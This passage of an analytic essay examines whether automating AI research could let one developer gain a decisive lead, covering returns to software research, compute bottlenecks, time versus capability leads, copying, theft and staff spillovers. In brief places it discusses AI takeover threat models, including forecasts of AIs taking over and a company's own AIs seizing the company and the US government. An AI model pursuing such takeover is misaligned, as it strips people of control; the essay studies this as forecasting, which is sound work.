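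Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubts the benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares models' task horizons. A task horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. At 80 percent success, the horizons that forecasters extrapolate from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees on its own research tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not matter much for the speed-up, because a model's horizon could double on real work and on benchmarks at the same time. But Naam finds that the gap is growing. If so, a doubled rate of progress on well-specified tasks could come with a much smaller gain in messy research work.

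Other people think that a doubling understates what AI has already done. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that progress comes from chips, data and research work, and that AI directly speeds up only the research. Suppose half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from research and half from growth in its other inputs. If the other inputs kept growing at the same rate, research would have to go three times as fast to double total progress (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Research labour would have to more than triple, because new ideas get harder to find and experiments still need chips. Linch is right that a given speed-up in progress takes a larger one in research labour. But this also means that the next increase in labour will speed up progress only weakly, and a developer needs faster progress to pull away from its competitors.

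*AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Companies list many things that may happen in such filings, so this is weak evidence about the date. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, who made the original case for gradual progress, now predicts very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AIs within six to twelve months.

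Forecasts like these rely on the speed-up growing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. But people were still choosing the projects and doing a good part of the work. The only way to estimate what happens when they no longer do is to model the research process.

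### The returns to software research

A developer can improve its AI without buying more chips by improving its software, which here means training methods and model designs as well as code. Improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. But if AI does the research, each improvement also adds research labour, because the same chips can then run more copies of the AI. Progress accelerates if the added labour outweighs the growing difficulty.

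Economists measure this with a number called the returns to software research, or *r*. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Doubling that effort makes software four times as efficient if *r* is 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if *r* is 0.5.

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When software doubles in efficiency, the company has twice as much research labour. Doubling efficiency again requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>, so this doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much work as the last one. With twice the labour, it takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>/2 times as long. When *r* is 1, the extra labour exactly cancels the extra work, and every doubling takes the same time. Each doubling is faster than the last if *r* is above 1 and slower if *r* is below 1.

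Small differences in *r* add up over many doublings. Ten of them make software about a thousand times as efficient:

| *r* | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 148 months |
| 1 | the same time | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 38 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 20 months |

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson looked for evidence on *r* in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They relied mostly on Epoch AI's work on how quickly different kinds of software improved as more people worked on them. The estimate of *r* was about 1.4 for computer vision, which includes programs that recognise objects in images, and about 0.8 for a chess engine. They concluded that once AI automates AI research, the feedback could well overcome the diminishing returns.

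The past figures need adjusting before they apply to a company with a fixed stock of chips. An efficient training method makes models more capable as well as cheaper, and more capable models do better research, so the true *r* may be higher than the efficiency data imply. But past researchers also had more chips every year to test their ideas on, and some of the apparent return on their effort came from those chips, which makes the true *r* lower.

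Davidson and Houlden made both kinds of adjustment in the Forethought study that gave the figure of 30,000 automated researchers. They settled on a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They also guessed that full automation would at first speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, and guessed how far software can improve before it reaches physical limits. They then ran their model many times with different values from these ranges.

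The result was a probability of about 60 percent that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, into less than one year, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten years. These estimates assume that a company has fully automated its research, which nobody had done by December 2026. Anthropic's estimated speed-up of 1.7 is below the range for the initial speed-up, as expected if people still do much of the work.

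The percentages sound more precise than they are. Davidson and Houlden treated each proportional change in *r* within their range as equally likely, which puts about 42 percent of the probability below 1, where progress slows after the initial jump. A central value of 0.8 instead of 1.2 would make the same model's forecast much less dramatic, and the evidence does not rule out either value. The initial speed-up is also a guess, and it matters a great deal because a big enough jump on the first day can squeeze several years of progress into one even if *r* is below 1.

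Even if the correct figure were 25 percent instead of 60 percent, the second premise of the escape argument would still have a fair chance of coming true.

### When chips are the bottleneck

Many people object that this analysis treats research as only thinking. Testing a new training method requires training a model with it, which takes chips. A company with a hundred times as many researchers and the same number of chips might get a hundred times as many good ideas, but it would still have to wait for chips to become available to test them.

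How serious this is depends on how well research labour can stand in for chips. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, which is a formula for how much output a given mixture of inputs yields. The usual choice here has a constant elasticity of substitution:

*Y* = [*aK*<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − *a*)*L*<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

*Y* is research output, *K* is the computing power available for experiments and *L* is research labour. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, labour and computing power are substitutes, and a company with plenty of one can largely do without more of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, like cooks and stoves, and the scarcer input limits output. The formula is undefined at σ = 1,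 but as σ approaches 1 it becomes *Y* = *K*<sup>*a*</sup>*L*<sup>1 − *a*</sup>.

When *K* and *L* both equal 1 and have equal weights, *Y* is also 1. If research labour then rises a hundredfold and computing power stays the same, the speedup depends on σ. With σ at 2, ρ is 0.5 and output is (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)<sup>2</sup>, so research goes about 30 times as fast. With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), so research goes only 1.98 times as fast.

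| σ | Research output with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 30 | 2,550 |

If σ is below 1, adding labour can raise research output only up to a ceiling. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, the ceiling is twice the starting output. On these assumptions, this would prevent a software intelligence explosion, whatever *r* had been in the past, because extra research labour would soon stop producing extra research.

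The ceiling depends on the weights, which can be roughly estimated from OpenAI's survey. If losing 30 percent of its computing power hurts a team about as much as losing 40 percent of its people, computing power has a weight of about 0.59. In the example, a hundredfold rise in labour would then multiply output by 22 if σ is 2, and by 1.7 if σ is 0.5. If computing power had a weight of only 0.1, the ceiling with σ at 0.5 would be 10, so a large speed-up would be possible even with labour and computing power as complements.

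A company that uses half its chips to run automated researchers has half as many left for experiments, unless it takes some of the chips that serve its customers.

Measurements of today's speed-ups cannot yet show whether the inputs to research are substitutes or complements. With equal weights, research that runs 1.7 times as fast could come from about two and a half times the labour if σ is 2 (substitutes), or about five times the labour if σ is 0.5 (complements). Doubling that labour would raise the speed-up to about 2.6 in the first case but only to 1.8 in the second. METR's failure to find a bottleneck so far is therefore less reassuring, or less alarming, than it sounds, because a company can have seen a healthy speed-up and still be close to a ceiling.

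### Four developers and two opposite answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. For each company they needed the number of research staff, their pay, the computing power available for research, and its price.

σ was inferred from how companies respond to prices. If computing power gets cheaper relative to researchers and companies respond by using far more of it per researcher, they are treating the two as substitutes. If the mix hardly changes when prices do, the two are probably complements.

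Whitfill and Wu ran this test with two specifications. The baseline measures computing power directly, without adjusting for model size. It gave an estimate of σ of about 2.6, which makes labour and computing power strong substitutes. The other specification counts experiments at close to the size of the company's best model, because researchers may learn little about a frontier model from tests on tiny ones and so need enough chips for large tests. This specification gave an estimate slightly below zero. A negative elasticity makes no sense in this model, so the natural reading is that σ is about zero and that labour and computing power are almost perfect complements.

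Invented figures show how the same history can produce both answers. Suppose that over some years computing power becomes four times cheaper relative to a researcher's pay, and companies respond by using 36 times as much of it per researcher. That strong response gives a σ of about 2.6, because 4<sup>2.6</sup> is roughly 36. But if the best models also come to need 36 times as much computing power, each researcher can run the same number of frontier-sized experiments as before. An experiment of that size now costs nine times as much relative to the researcher's pay, yet the number of experiments per researcher has not changed, so σ is zero.

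In the example with equal weights, a hundredfold rise in labour multiplies research output by about 35 on the baseline estimate but adds almost nothing on the frontier estimate.

So the statistics are inconclusive without an assumption about how large an experiment has to be. Davidson argued in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that researchers who are short of chips can run smaller experiments and plan them more carefully. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips supports more experiments as software improves. And a large number of very capable researchers might find ways of working that a company with a few hundred people has never needed.

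These are good points, but some results from small models fail to hold in large ones, and developers usually use the compute they save to train larger models, so the next frontier experiment again needs a lot of compute. In a software intelligence explosion, developers could not keep training larger models for long, because their supply of chips would be fixed. Davidson's argument about experiments needing less compute is therefore stronger for the future than for the years that Whitfill and Wu studied.

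In August 2026 OpenAI placed security restrictions on research with its Astra model, which created something like a natural experiment. Researchers' chip use for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the following week. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed chips. Researchers clearly had other experiments waiting, which suggests that chips were scarce. It also shows that researchers can do useful work on models other than the company's best one. OpenAI did not measure how much they learned from the replacement experiments, and we would need to know that to choose between the two specifications.

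The data are another weakness. Private companies do not publish most of what Whitfill and Wu needed, so many of the inputs are estimates based on press reports, company filings and other public sources. The share of computing power that went to research is especially uncertain. The sample is small, with four companies over about ten years. The method also assumes that each company chose the cheapest mixture of staff and chips for the research it wanted. That may not be true of a young company that cannot hire fast enough or get the chips it ordered.

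Even with better records, an estimate from this period may poorly predict the effects of full automation. Over the decade, developers added computing power faster than they added researchers, so the data cover only a rising number of chips per researcher. Full automation would suddenly reverse this, raising the number of researchers per chip a hundredfold.

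## Leads measured in months and leads measured in capability

How far a developer gets ahead of its rivals by quadrupling its research speed depends on how long it has the extra speed to itself, and on whether we measure the lead in time or in capability. The fourfold speedup does not put it four times as far ahead. While everyone's pace is steady, the time lead and the capability gap rise and fall together, but when the pace changes, one can grow while the other shrinks.

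If every frontier developer's effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer that is three months (a quarter of a year) ahead has 10<sup>0.25</sup>, or about 1.8, times the follower's effective compute. If both developers then go ten times as fast and the follower is still three months behind, those three months contain as much progress as two and a half years did before. The leader then has 10<sup>2.5</sup>, or about 316, times the follower's effective compute.

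The practical value of such a gap is hard to estimate. In 2025, in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson and Kokotajlo discussed an even faster case, a software intelligence explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo and others. Davidson estimated that a six-month lead would then amount to about a millionfold gap in effective compute, the same increase that turned 30,000 automated researchers into 30 million faster ones in his earlier illustration. The leader's researchers would also be smarter, by perhaps twice the difference between a median expert and a top one. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a six-month lead would amount to a 3.2-fold gap.

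### Kokotajlo's argument from hoarded ideas

In August 2019 Kokotajlo tried to show that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if Christiano was right about gradual progress. His premise was Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo argued that since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of all the others could probably have conquered them. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane could easily have defeated one built 30 years earlier. If progress goes 10 to 100 times as fast, the equivalent of a 30-year lead is between three years and about four months. Technology projects quite often get that far ahead of their competitors. A leading AI project would then have to keep its lead only for the few years the transition lasted.

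He supported this with a toy model in which several projects discover ideas. A project can publish an idea for everyone to use, or hoard it, which forces the others to rediscover it. The more ideas a project can use, the faster it discovers new ones. The leader can use all the public ideas plus its own hoard, so it progresses faster than any other project.

In Kokotajlo's model, the leader pulls away from each of its competitors even if the rest of the world combined discovers far more than it does, because it can use their published work and they can't use its secrets. The model was a reply to people who thought a project could pull away only by innovating faster than everyone else combined.

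Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but people smuggled out the blueprints and the expertise. Kokotajlo thought that an AI company would do better, because it has far fewer people than a national economy and would need to keep its secrets for a few years at most. He also expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its bomb four years after the United States.

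### The mistake

A few months later Kokotajlo noticed that he had confused leads measured in hoarded ideas with leads measured in clock time. As far as he could tell, none of his critics had caught the error. He explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage.

Suppose a leader has 100 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 ideas a year from its own work and from what others publish, so the leader is a year ahead. Then progress everywhere speeds up tenfold. The follower now gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the number it lacks grows to 150. The lead has grown by half when measured in ideas, but the follower needs only 0.15 years, or about eight weeks, to catch up.

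Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. In his model, if no project shares anything, the distance between the cars grows as they speed up, but they stay three seconds apart. Projects also learn from public work, which acts like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. If the leader gets 90 percent of its new ideas from public work, the wind provides most of its acceleration, so the distance between the cars grows only slightly and the time between them shrinks sharply.

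The 2019 argument required a lead of up to three years to last while everything sped up. At ten times the old pace, three years bring as much progress as 30 years did before, so a leader would have to widen its capability gap tenfold to stay three years ahead. Kokotajlo wrote that if most of the acceleration comes from public work, this is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century. He stood by his claims that short leads could be decisive and that such leads are fairly common, but he no longer thought the argument as a whole worked.

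A reader asked Kokotajlo whether the ability to dominate others would depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. He answered "Maybe" and called his own model "a bit janky". The reader was probably right, since an army with better weapons wins because of those weapons, however recently its enemy fell behind. This slightly changes what the correction means. A general acceleration that everyone shares does not weaken the leader relative to its rivals, but it also doesn't give the leader the much larger capability gap that a decisive advantage would require.

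Much therefore depends on how much of the acceleration is shared. Kokotajlo suggested that a corporation doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He didn't explain how he arrived at the figure, so we shouldn't put much weight on it.

Even so, private automated researchers could get a company to such a share. Suppose a company does 10 percent of the field's research and then quadruples its speed while everyone else's stays the same. It now does 40 units of research to everyone else's 90, or 31 percent of the total. At the speed-up of about 1.7 times that METR's figures imply for Anthropic, its share would rise only from 10 to 16 percent. A company that started with 20 percent would reach half with a fourfold speed-up. These shares would fall again as soon as the other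 developers automated their own research.

Christiano and Kokotajlo agreed more than either had thought. Christiano accepted that a major world power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that it would need less and less time to do so as progress accelerated. He doubted that a company could, because companies start with a tiny fraction of the world's resources. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a company taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery" rather than war, probably after its own AIs had taken over the company.

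### A model with three numbers

The cars and the wind are the two extremes, in which rivals get either no help accelerating or nearly all the help they need. Automated research inside one developer probably falls between them. The following model is only an illustration, but it is simple enough to work out by hand.

A month of progress here means the progress a developer made in a month at the old pace, before anyone had automated researchers. The leader is *t* months ahead when it automates its research, which multiplies its speed by *s*. Its rivals continue at the old pace for *d* months and then speed up by the same factor, either because they get access to the leader's automated researchers or because they have built their own. The delay *d* can't be longer than *t*, since after *t* months the rivals will have reached the same stage without help.

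During the delay, the leader makes *sd* months' worth of progress and its rivals make *d*. The capability gap therefore grows from *t* to

*t* + (*s* − 1)*d*

and stays there, because everyone now moves at the same speed. A rival now covers *s* months' worth of old progress every month, so the time lead is the gap divided by *s*.

If the leader starts three months ahead and speeds up fourfold, the results are:

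| Months before rivals speed up (*d*) | Capability gap, in months of old-pace progress | Gap in effective compute, if the old pace was tenfold a year | Time lead, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.8-fold | 0.75 |
| 1 | 6 | 3.2-fold | 1.5 |
| 3 | 12 | 10-fold | 3 |

If the delay is three months, rivals get no help from the leader's models and have to automate research themselves. In this case, which is the best one for the leader, its capability gap quadruples, but it is still only three months ahead. If there is no delay, rivals can rent the same automated researchers on the day the leader gets them. The capability gap is then no larger than before, and rivals can close it in about three weeks instead of three months.

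The time lead can also be written as *d* + (*t* − *d*)/*s*. A rival works at the old pace for *d* months. It then needs another *t* − *d* months of old-pace work to reach the leader's starting point, and it does this work *s* times as fast. If *t* is three months, the delay *d* is one month and the speed-up *s* is fourfold, the lead is one month plus half a month, or one and a half months.

As *s* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the time lead approaches *d*. With a tenfold speed-up and a one-month delay, a leader that began three months ahead ends up only 1.2 months ahead, although its capability gap has grown to 12 months of progress at the old pace. If automated researchers speed up research enormously, a developer's lead depends almost entirely on how long it can keep them private, and hardly at all on its earlier lead. The earlier lead matters much more when the speed-up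 is modest. With a speed-up of 1.7 and the same one-month delay, the same leader ends up 2.2 months ahead.

Access may also help a rival more than the model assumes. *Parker Whitfill's quick takes* describes a scenario in which OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A fast follower then uses GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and takes the lead, having spent far less on research because it never had to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. In the model, the follower would still be behind even if it got access without delay, because using the leader's automated researchers does not give it the methods the leader discovered earlier.

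Whitfill's follower overtakes only if it has more chips or if GPT-8 can quickly supply the missing methods. The second is plausible because GPT-8 would be a very good AI researcher, and a method is easier to find when you know somebody has already made one work. Whitfill doubted OpenAI could stop GPT-8 from helping competitors, legally or technically. People who replied thought OpenAI would instead keep its best models in-house or limit how much outsiders could use them. Either policy makes *d* longer.

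The model also treats automation as a single jump, whereas developers are automating their research bit by bit. A smooth acceleration gives much the same result. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses a formula for economies that grow faster as they get bigger:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub>/(1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*)

*Y* is a country's output, *Y*<sub>0</sub> is its output at the start, *t* is the time since the start, and *k* sets how quickly growth accelerates. Davidson, who wrote the essay, used the formula to show how the biggest economy could eventually make up nearly all of the world economy.

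We can apply the same formula to two developers, with the leader starting at 1, the follower at 0.8, and *k* at 0.05 a month. The leader is at first 1.25 times as capable as the follower. After 18 months, the leader has reached 10 and the follower 2.9, so the leader is 3.5 times as capable. The follower is still five months behind, as it was at the start. If both had grown at the same constant percentage rate, the ratio would have stayed at 1.25. A developer can therefore pull far ahead in capability simply because everyone's progress is accelerating, even if its lead in months stays the same.

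### When the time lead itself grows

The time lead grows only if the leader is faster than its rival will be at the same stage of development. Being faster on the same date isn't enough, because when progress is accelerating, the leader will be faster on any given date even if the rival follows the same path a fixed number of months behind.

The most obvious way to be faster at the same stage is to have more chips. In the earlier example, the leader is three months ahead and speeds up fourfold. If its rival has fewer chips, automation might make the rival only three times as fast. When the rival automates its research, three months after the leader, the capability gap is again 12 months of old-pace progress, but the rival needs four months to cover it instead of three. After another year, the gap is 24 months of old-pace progress and the time lead is eight months. The time lead will keep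 growing for as long as the difference in chips lasts.

An advantage in chips helps a follower as much as a leader. If the rival in this example had enough chips to go six times as fast after automation, it would close the gap of 12 in six months. Kokotajlo accepted this in his exchange with Davidson. He had argued that even a small country such as Israel could outgrow the rest of the world if it was six months ahead in an intelligence explosion. To make this concrete, he supposed that Israel had 5 percent of the world's computing power and the United States had more than ten times as much. He immediately withdrew the example because he thought the United States would catch up pretty fast.

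A leader might turn a short head start into an advantage in chips. Forethought describes a scenario in which a company automates its research first, rapidly improves its algorithms and then buys up most of the world's AI computing power. Its demonstrations attract more investment than anyone else's, and its better algorithms get more out of every chip, so it can afford to pay more for each one. But if suppliers have already sold their output, a developer with a three-month lead could easily lose it before the new chips were running.

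Politics and sabotage might work faster than buying chips. Davidson mentioned cyberattacks on competitors and lobbying for favourable regulation. Kokotajlo found it all too plausible that a leading company would persuade the US government to combine every developer's computing power in one project, with the stated aim of beating China. The combined chips would then mostly run the leader's models, because those would be the best. This is speculation, but it fits the condition for a growing time lead, because rivals would move through every later stage more slowly than the leader had.

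There is also a feedback that doesn't require any special access to chips. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, modelled two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, with one gap in the quality of their AI technology (Δ*x*) and another in how widely they use it (Δ*z*). When hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial advantages have run out, the gaps change as follows:

dΔ*x*/d*t* = λ<sub>*x*</sub>Δ*x* + βΔ*z*

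dΔ*z*/d*t* = ρΔ*x* + λ<sub>*z*</sub>Δ*z*

λ<sub>*x*</sub> is the effect of the technology gap on itself. If it is negative, the follower catches up by learning from the leader. At −0.14 a year, for example, the gap would halve every five years. If it is positive, the gap widens because better AI helps the leader build still better AI. λ<sub>*z*</sub> is the effect of the gap in use on itself. The other two numbers connect the gaps. β measures how much the leader learns from using its AI more widely, and ρ measures how much having better AI increases its use.

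Even if each gap would close on its own, the two can grow together when βρ is greater than λ<sub>*x*</sub>λ<sub>*z*</sub>. If both λs are −0.14, their product is about 0.02. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the gaps eventually shrink by about 4 percent a year. If β and ρ are both 0.2, their product is 0.04 and the gaps eventually grow by about 6 percent a year. A moderate increase in the strength of the feedback can therefore turn a fading lead into one that grows without limit.

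A frontier developer has a similar loop: a better model attracts more users, whose usage and payments help improve the next model. The loop can continue despite a shortage of hardware. In Sytsma's model, scarce hardware at first limits how widely the leader can use its AI. But if the leader spends its extra income on hardware faster than the follower can, the shortage then mainly holds back the follower.

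Sytsma's equations are useful for laying out the possibilities, but they are weak evidence about companies. They describe whole economies in which AI can replace all human labour, and the gaps in them are in capability and use, not in time. The two cars on the ramp would count as diverging, even though they stay three seconds apart. Sytsma also notes that catching up may get easier as the gap grows, because there is more to copy. The gap would then eventually stop growing, though it would still be large.

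### What happens when progress slows down

A capability gap that opened because progress sped up will shrink when progress slows. In the model with three numbers, the leader that kept its automated researchers private for the full three months ended up 12 months of old-pace progress ahead. Suppose automated research eventually uses up the easy improvements, and every developer drops back to the old pace when it reaches that stage. The leader gets there first, and over the next three months it makes three months' worth of progress while the rival, still going four times as fast, makes 12. The gap falls from 12 months to 3. If progress instead stops completely because software has reached some ultimate limit, the rival catches up three months after the leader stops.

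The returns to software research, *r*, have a similar effect, but without a sudden stop. Suppose two developers are on the same path, three months apart, and each needs six months for its first doubling of software efficiency. At first, the leader's software is about 1.4 times as efficient as the follower's. After the leader's tenth doubling, it is 2.6 times as efficient if *r* is 1.2, but only 1.07 times as efficient if *r* is 0.8. The evidence does not settle whether *r* is above or below 1, so it is unclear whether a fixed time lead will be worth more or less in the future.

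A temporary lead could still have permanent effects if the leader used it in time. Davidson thought that countries without the leading AI would get access to roughly equal AI once the software intelligence explosion ended, and could then catch up in industry. Kokotajlo expected that by then the leader would be far enough along in building robots and factories to cut the others off and outgrow them.

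Forethought's essay includes a rough calculation of how fast a single company would need to grow to overtake the rest of the world. The company starts with $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and robots, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If it has nine months before a rival matches its AI, its capital must double every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson estimated that just after full automation, physical capital would take about a year to double, and at first he thought the company would probably fail. He later found its success more plausible, though still unlikely, because by the end of a software intelligence explosion it would have much better AI than at the beginning.

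Even a very large gap may not be decisive. In an exchange with Davidson in the same discussion, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that the American economy is about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. The United States still can't dominate North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he should have addressed this, and answered that a big enough technological advantage would probably let the leader disable its opponents' weapons at some point.

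### Whether copying speeds up too

The argument so far assumes that the rival does all its own research after automation. In practice it would also copy some of the leader's research, which can limit the gap. Christiano has argued that when progress is fast enough, a 12-month lead becomes as hard to hold as a 30-year lead in aviation. No aircraft maker has kept competitors from copying it for anything like 30 years. If he is right, an AI developer should find it very hard to keep a lead of even a few months once research has sped up greatly.

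Whether he is right depends on how much copying speeds up, as another invented example shows. Each month, the leader makes four months' worth of progress at the old pace, and its rival makes three through its own research. The rival also copies 5 percent of the gap each month. The gap grows until it reaches 20 months' worth of old-pace progress. Copying then gives the rival one extra month's worth each month, so it moves as fast as the leader. Because both now make four months' worth of progress a month, the rival is five months behind.

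Suppose both companies' research becomes ten times faster. If copying also speeds up tenfold, to 50 percent of the gap each month, the gap stays at 20 and the time lead falls from five months to half a month. This is Christiano's case. If copying stays at 5 percent a month, the time lead is still five months and is no harder to hold than before, but the capability gap grows tenfold, to 200.

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about how much copying would speed up, although their example was one country copying another's products. Kokotajlo argued that if one country made progress at 100 times the normal speed, foreign engineers would still need about as long as before to take a new product apart, understand it and build their own version. Davidson saw no reason for copying to speed up less than invention, since someone who copies starts with clues, such as the product itself or a public demonstration,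 and would have AI to help with the rest.

Davidson had assumed that both sides had equally good AI, while Kokotajlo had assumed that only the leader had superhuman AI. Kokotajlo then agreed that a rival with its own superhuman AI would copy faster than humans can, though still more slowly than the leader invents. He estimated from *AI 2027* that when the leader's algorithmic research was going 100 times as fast as human research, a project six months behind would not yet have AI as good as the best human researchers. Davidson accepted that in an explosion that fast, copying with the weaker AI could well be too slow.

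If they are right, how fast a rival can copy depends on how far behind it already is. A developer one month behind has AI almost as good as the leader's and can copy at nearly the leader's speed, while one a year behind may have to rely mostly on people. Small leads would then tend to shrink and large ones to last, contrary to Sytsma's suggestion that catching up gets easier as the gap grows. Both effects are plausible, since a bigger gap gives the rival more to copy but worse tools to copy it with, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

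Yudkowsky's objection to Christiano was more basic. The comparison with aviation assumes that the whole field speeds up, so that every rival is also moving faster by the time the leader tries to hold its lead. Yudkowsky did not expect the world to speed up before the most powerful AI arrived. He expected world economic growth to stay at around 5 percent a year until a sudden end, partly because regulation and bureaucracy would keep weaker AI from having much effect. He wrote that a vaccine could already be designed in a day and that most of the remaining delay was bureaucratic. This argument is stronger for the economy than for AI research, where a company can use a new tool without anyone's permission. Several frontier developers already use AI heavily in their research, so it is unlikely that only one of them will speed up.

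Theft could shorten time leads even if ordinary copying does not speed up. As AI gets better at hacking, rivals may find it easier to steal code, training data or model weights, unless AI helps defenders at least as much as attackers. Stolen weights would give a rival both the automated researchers and a model as good as the leader's own. A rival that stole everything every two months would stay at most about two months behind, plus the time it needed to get the stolen system running. But if progress were ten times faster, a two-month lead would equal 20 months of progress at the old pace. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, that would be a 46-fold gap. To keep the capability gap from growing, thefts would have to become ten times as frequent.

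Kokotajlo expected theft to become less frequent. As AIs replace human researchers, fewer people will know anything worth stealing, and spies can't take jobs that AIs do. A developer with better AI should also be better at defending its computers. Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but he suspected that they had never mattered as much as what companies sell and publish.

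## How rivals learn what the leader knows

The third premise of the escape argument is that when automated research speeds up the leader, rivals do not catch up correspondingly faster. Rivals catch up partly through spillover, which is knowledge they gain without doing all the work of finding it themselves. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published the first systematic survey of how fast such knowledge spreads, using data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals knew about a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months, and they generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

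If AI secrets also took a year to get out while research went four times as fast, rivals would learn of each advance only after the leader had made what used to be four years of further progress. But Mansfield's firms are an imperfect guide to AI. A manufacturer that discovers a competitor's process may have to build a plant to use it, whereas an AI developer may only have to change some code and train a new model.

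How much a rival gains also depends on what it copies. It can copy a result, such as a model's answers, or the process that produced it, including the training methods, the data and the lessons of failed experiments. Copying a result brings the rival closer to where the leader was at the time, while copying the process also helps it with the next model. A model's weights are an unusual kind of result because a rival that copies them can use the model to do research.

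### Staff who change employer

Researchers who move to a competitor take their knowledge of the process with them. Much of it is tacit, meaning they learned it by doing the work and could not easily write it down.

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, measured how much companies gain from such moves. They used more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to map the movement of AI workers among over 16,000 American companies, then tested whether companies became more productive when they hired from firms that had invested heavily in AI. The productivity gain was around 0.5 percent, compared with the 2 to 3 percent that earlier research found for ordinary IT workers. But AI workers made up only about 0.2 percent of the workforce, while IT workers made up 2 percent. Relative to their numbers, the gain from AI workers was two to three times as large.

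Nearly all the gain came from hiring people who had worked at companies that had few layers of management and experimented rapidly. These hires had held more varied roles and got larger pay rises when they moved. Frontier developers are probably more like these companies than like a large bank, so their staff should be especially useful to competitors. However, the study covers publicly listed companies, most of which use AI rather than build frontier models. It also measures productivity, which is only loosely related to how many months a rival gains on the leader.

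Some employers try to close this channel with non-compete agreements, which bar people from joining a competitor for some time after they leave. American states differ in how strictly they enforce these agreements, and Wang and colleagues used the differences to test whether hiring caused the gains. A state's rules affect how easily people change jobs but should have little other effect on a company's productivity. The results pointed in the same direction as before, though Wang and colleagues did not rely on this test for the size of the effect.

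OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in California, where courts refuse to enforce almost all non-competes. They can still sue a former employee who takes code or documents, but it is much harder to stop someone from acting on the knowledge that an expensive approach failed.

Job moves can also help the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that people move in both directions between richer and poorer developers, and that the richer ones pay better. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A leader that loses ten researchers and hires ten from its competitors may learn as much as it gives away.

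As automated researchers do more of the work, the people who supervise them may know which methods succeeded without knowing in detail how those methods work. A rival that hired such a supervisor would learn much less than it does from a hands-on researcher today. But in late 2026 people at frontier developers were still choosing the projects, so a rival could learn a lot by hiring them.

### Publications and talk

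Publishing a method in a paper makes it available to everyone at once. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models, and other companies built their products on it.

*Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) examined 800,000 publications by American listed companies between 1980 and 2015, along with the patents that cited them. Companies produced more research when their own inventions used it and less when their rivals' inventions did. Over the period, citations to a company's research grew faster in rivals' patents than in its own.

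For a developer with automated researchers, both considerations favour secrecy. The developer can use a discovery immediately to improve those researchers, and so can any rival that reads about it. A leading developer that expects its lead to grow therefore has little reason to publish its best methods, and it can close this channel by not submitting papers about them.

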